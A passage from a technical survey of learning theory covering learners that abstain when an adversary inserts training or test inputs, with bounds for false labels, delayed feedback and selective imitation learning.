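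Inserted examples can do harm even when they are correctly labelled. Edelman and Goel recount an earlier result that halfspaces in the plane are not robustly learnable if an attacker can add correctly labelled training examples and the learner must always answer. That attacker may use many insertions to cause a single wrong prediction, which achieves little in the injection model because one error hardly changes the total. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study insertions into a training set when the test input is drawn from the underlying distribution. Even then, correctly labelled insertions can make some otherwise optimal learners suboptimal, including majority votes, though ERM is unaffected.

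False labels are worse for the methods above, because V can lose the true rule after a single false label. Heinzler analysed thresholds with random label noise. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels on both honest and inserted inputs, for halfspaces and some richer classes, including networks with threshold activations.

Montasser's method uses brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions, one never above a given classifier and the other never below it. For example, the thresholds 0.49 and 0.51 bracket every threshold between them. The learner chooses brackets whose functions agree on all past inputs, so those functions rarely disagree on a new honest input. Each bracket acts as an expert that answers where its functions agree and abstains elsewhere. The learner follows a randomly chosen expert, and a wrong answer lowers an expert's weight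 but doesn't eliminate the expert.

With arbitrary labels, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier in H and the number of honest abstentions are both on the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. If all labels are correct, both are on the order of √T. For halfspaces and adaptive adversaries, this also improves on the last row of the table by reducing the factor p^5 to roughly p.

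The guarantee for arbitrary labels is still weak when many labels are false. If the adversary inserts 200,000 inputs with wrong labels, the true rule makes 200,000 "mistakes". The guarantee then allows the learner at least that many mistakes, all of which could be on honest inputs.

### If feedback is missing or late

A learner that abstains may never see the correct label, for instance if nobody reviews the input. The 2023 algorithm keeps its guarantee without those labels if the distribution is known. When the distribution is unknown, a learner that stored the labels it received would have a biased sample, because its own decisions would determine which labels it saw. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm therefore stores every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and regularly restarts with the full class. Against oblivious adversaries, it achieves nearly the same tradeoff,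 with an extra term of order d·(log T)³ in the number of honest abstentions.

These results still assume that any label the learner receives arrives before the next input. If labels arrive 1,000 rounds late, an adversary can repeat an input that the classifier gets wrong until the first label arrives. A learner that updates only when it sees a label will give the same wrong answer each time, so it can make 1,000 mistakes instead of one.

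### Sequences of actions

Selective imitation learning extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, but it still relies on a batch collected in advance, so it does not cover the injection model. The bounds of Goel, Pei and Wang imply that applying Rejectron separately to each of 100 steps would require about 10,000 times as many recordings as checking whole sequences.

The bound does not otherwise depend on the number of steps when the candidate policies are deterministic and form a finite list that includes the expert's. With a million candidate policies and a million recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in the original environment is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence. In the new environment, the extra cost before stopping is at most about 14% of the largest possible total cost.
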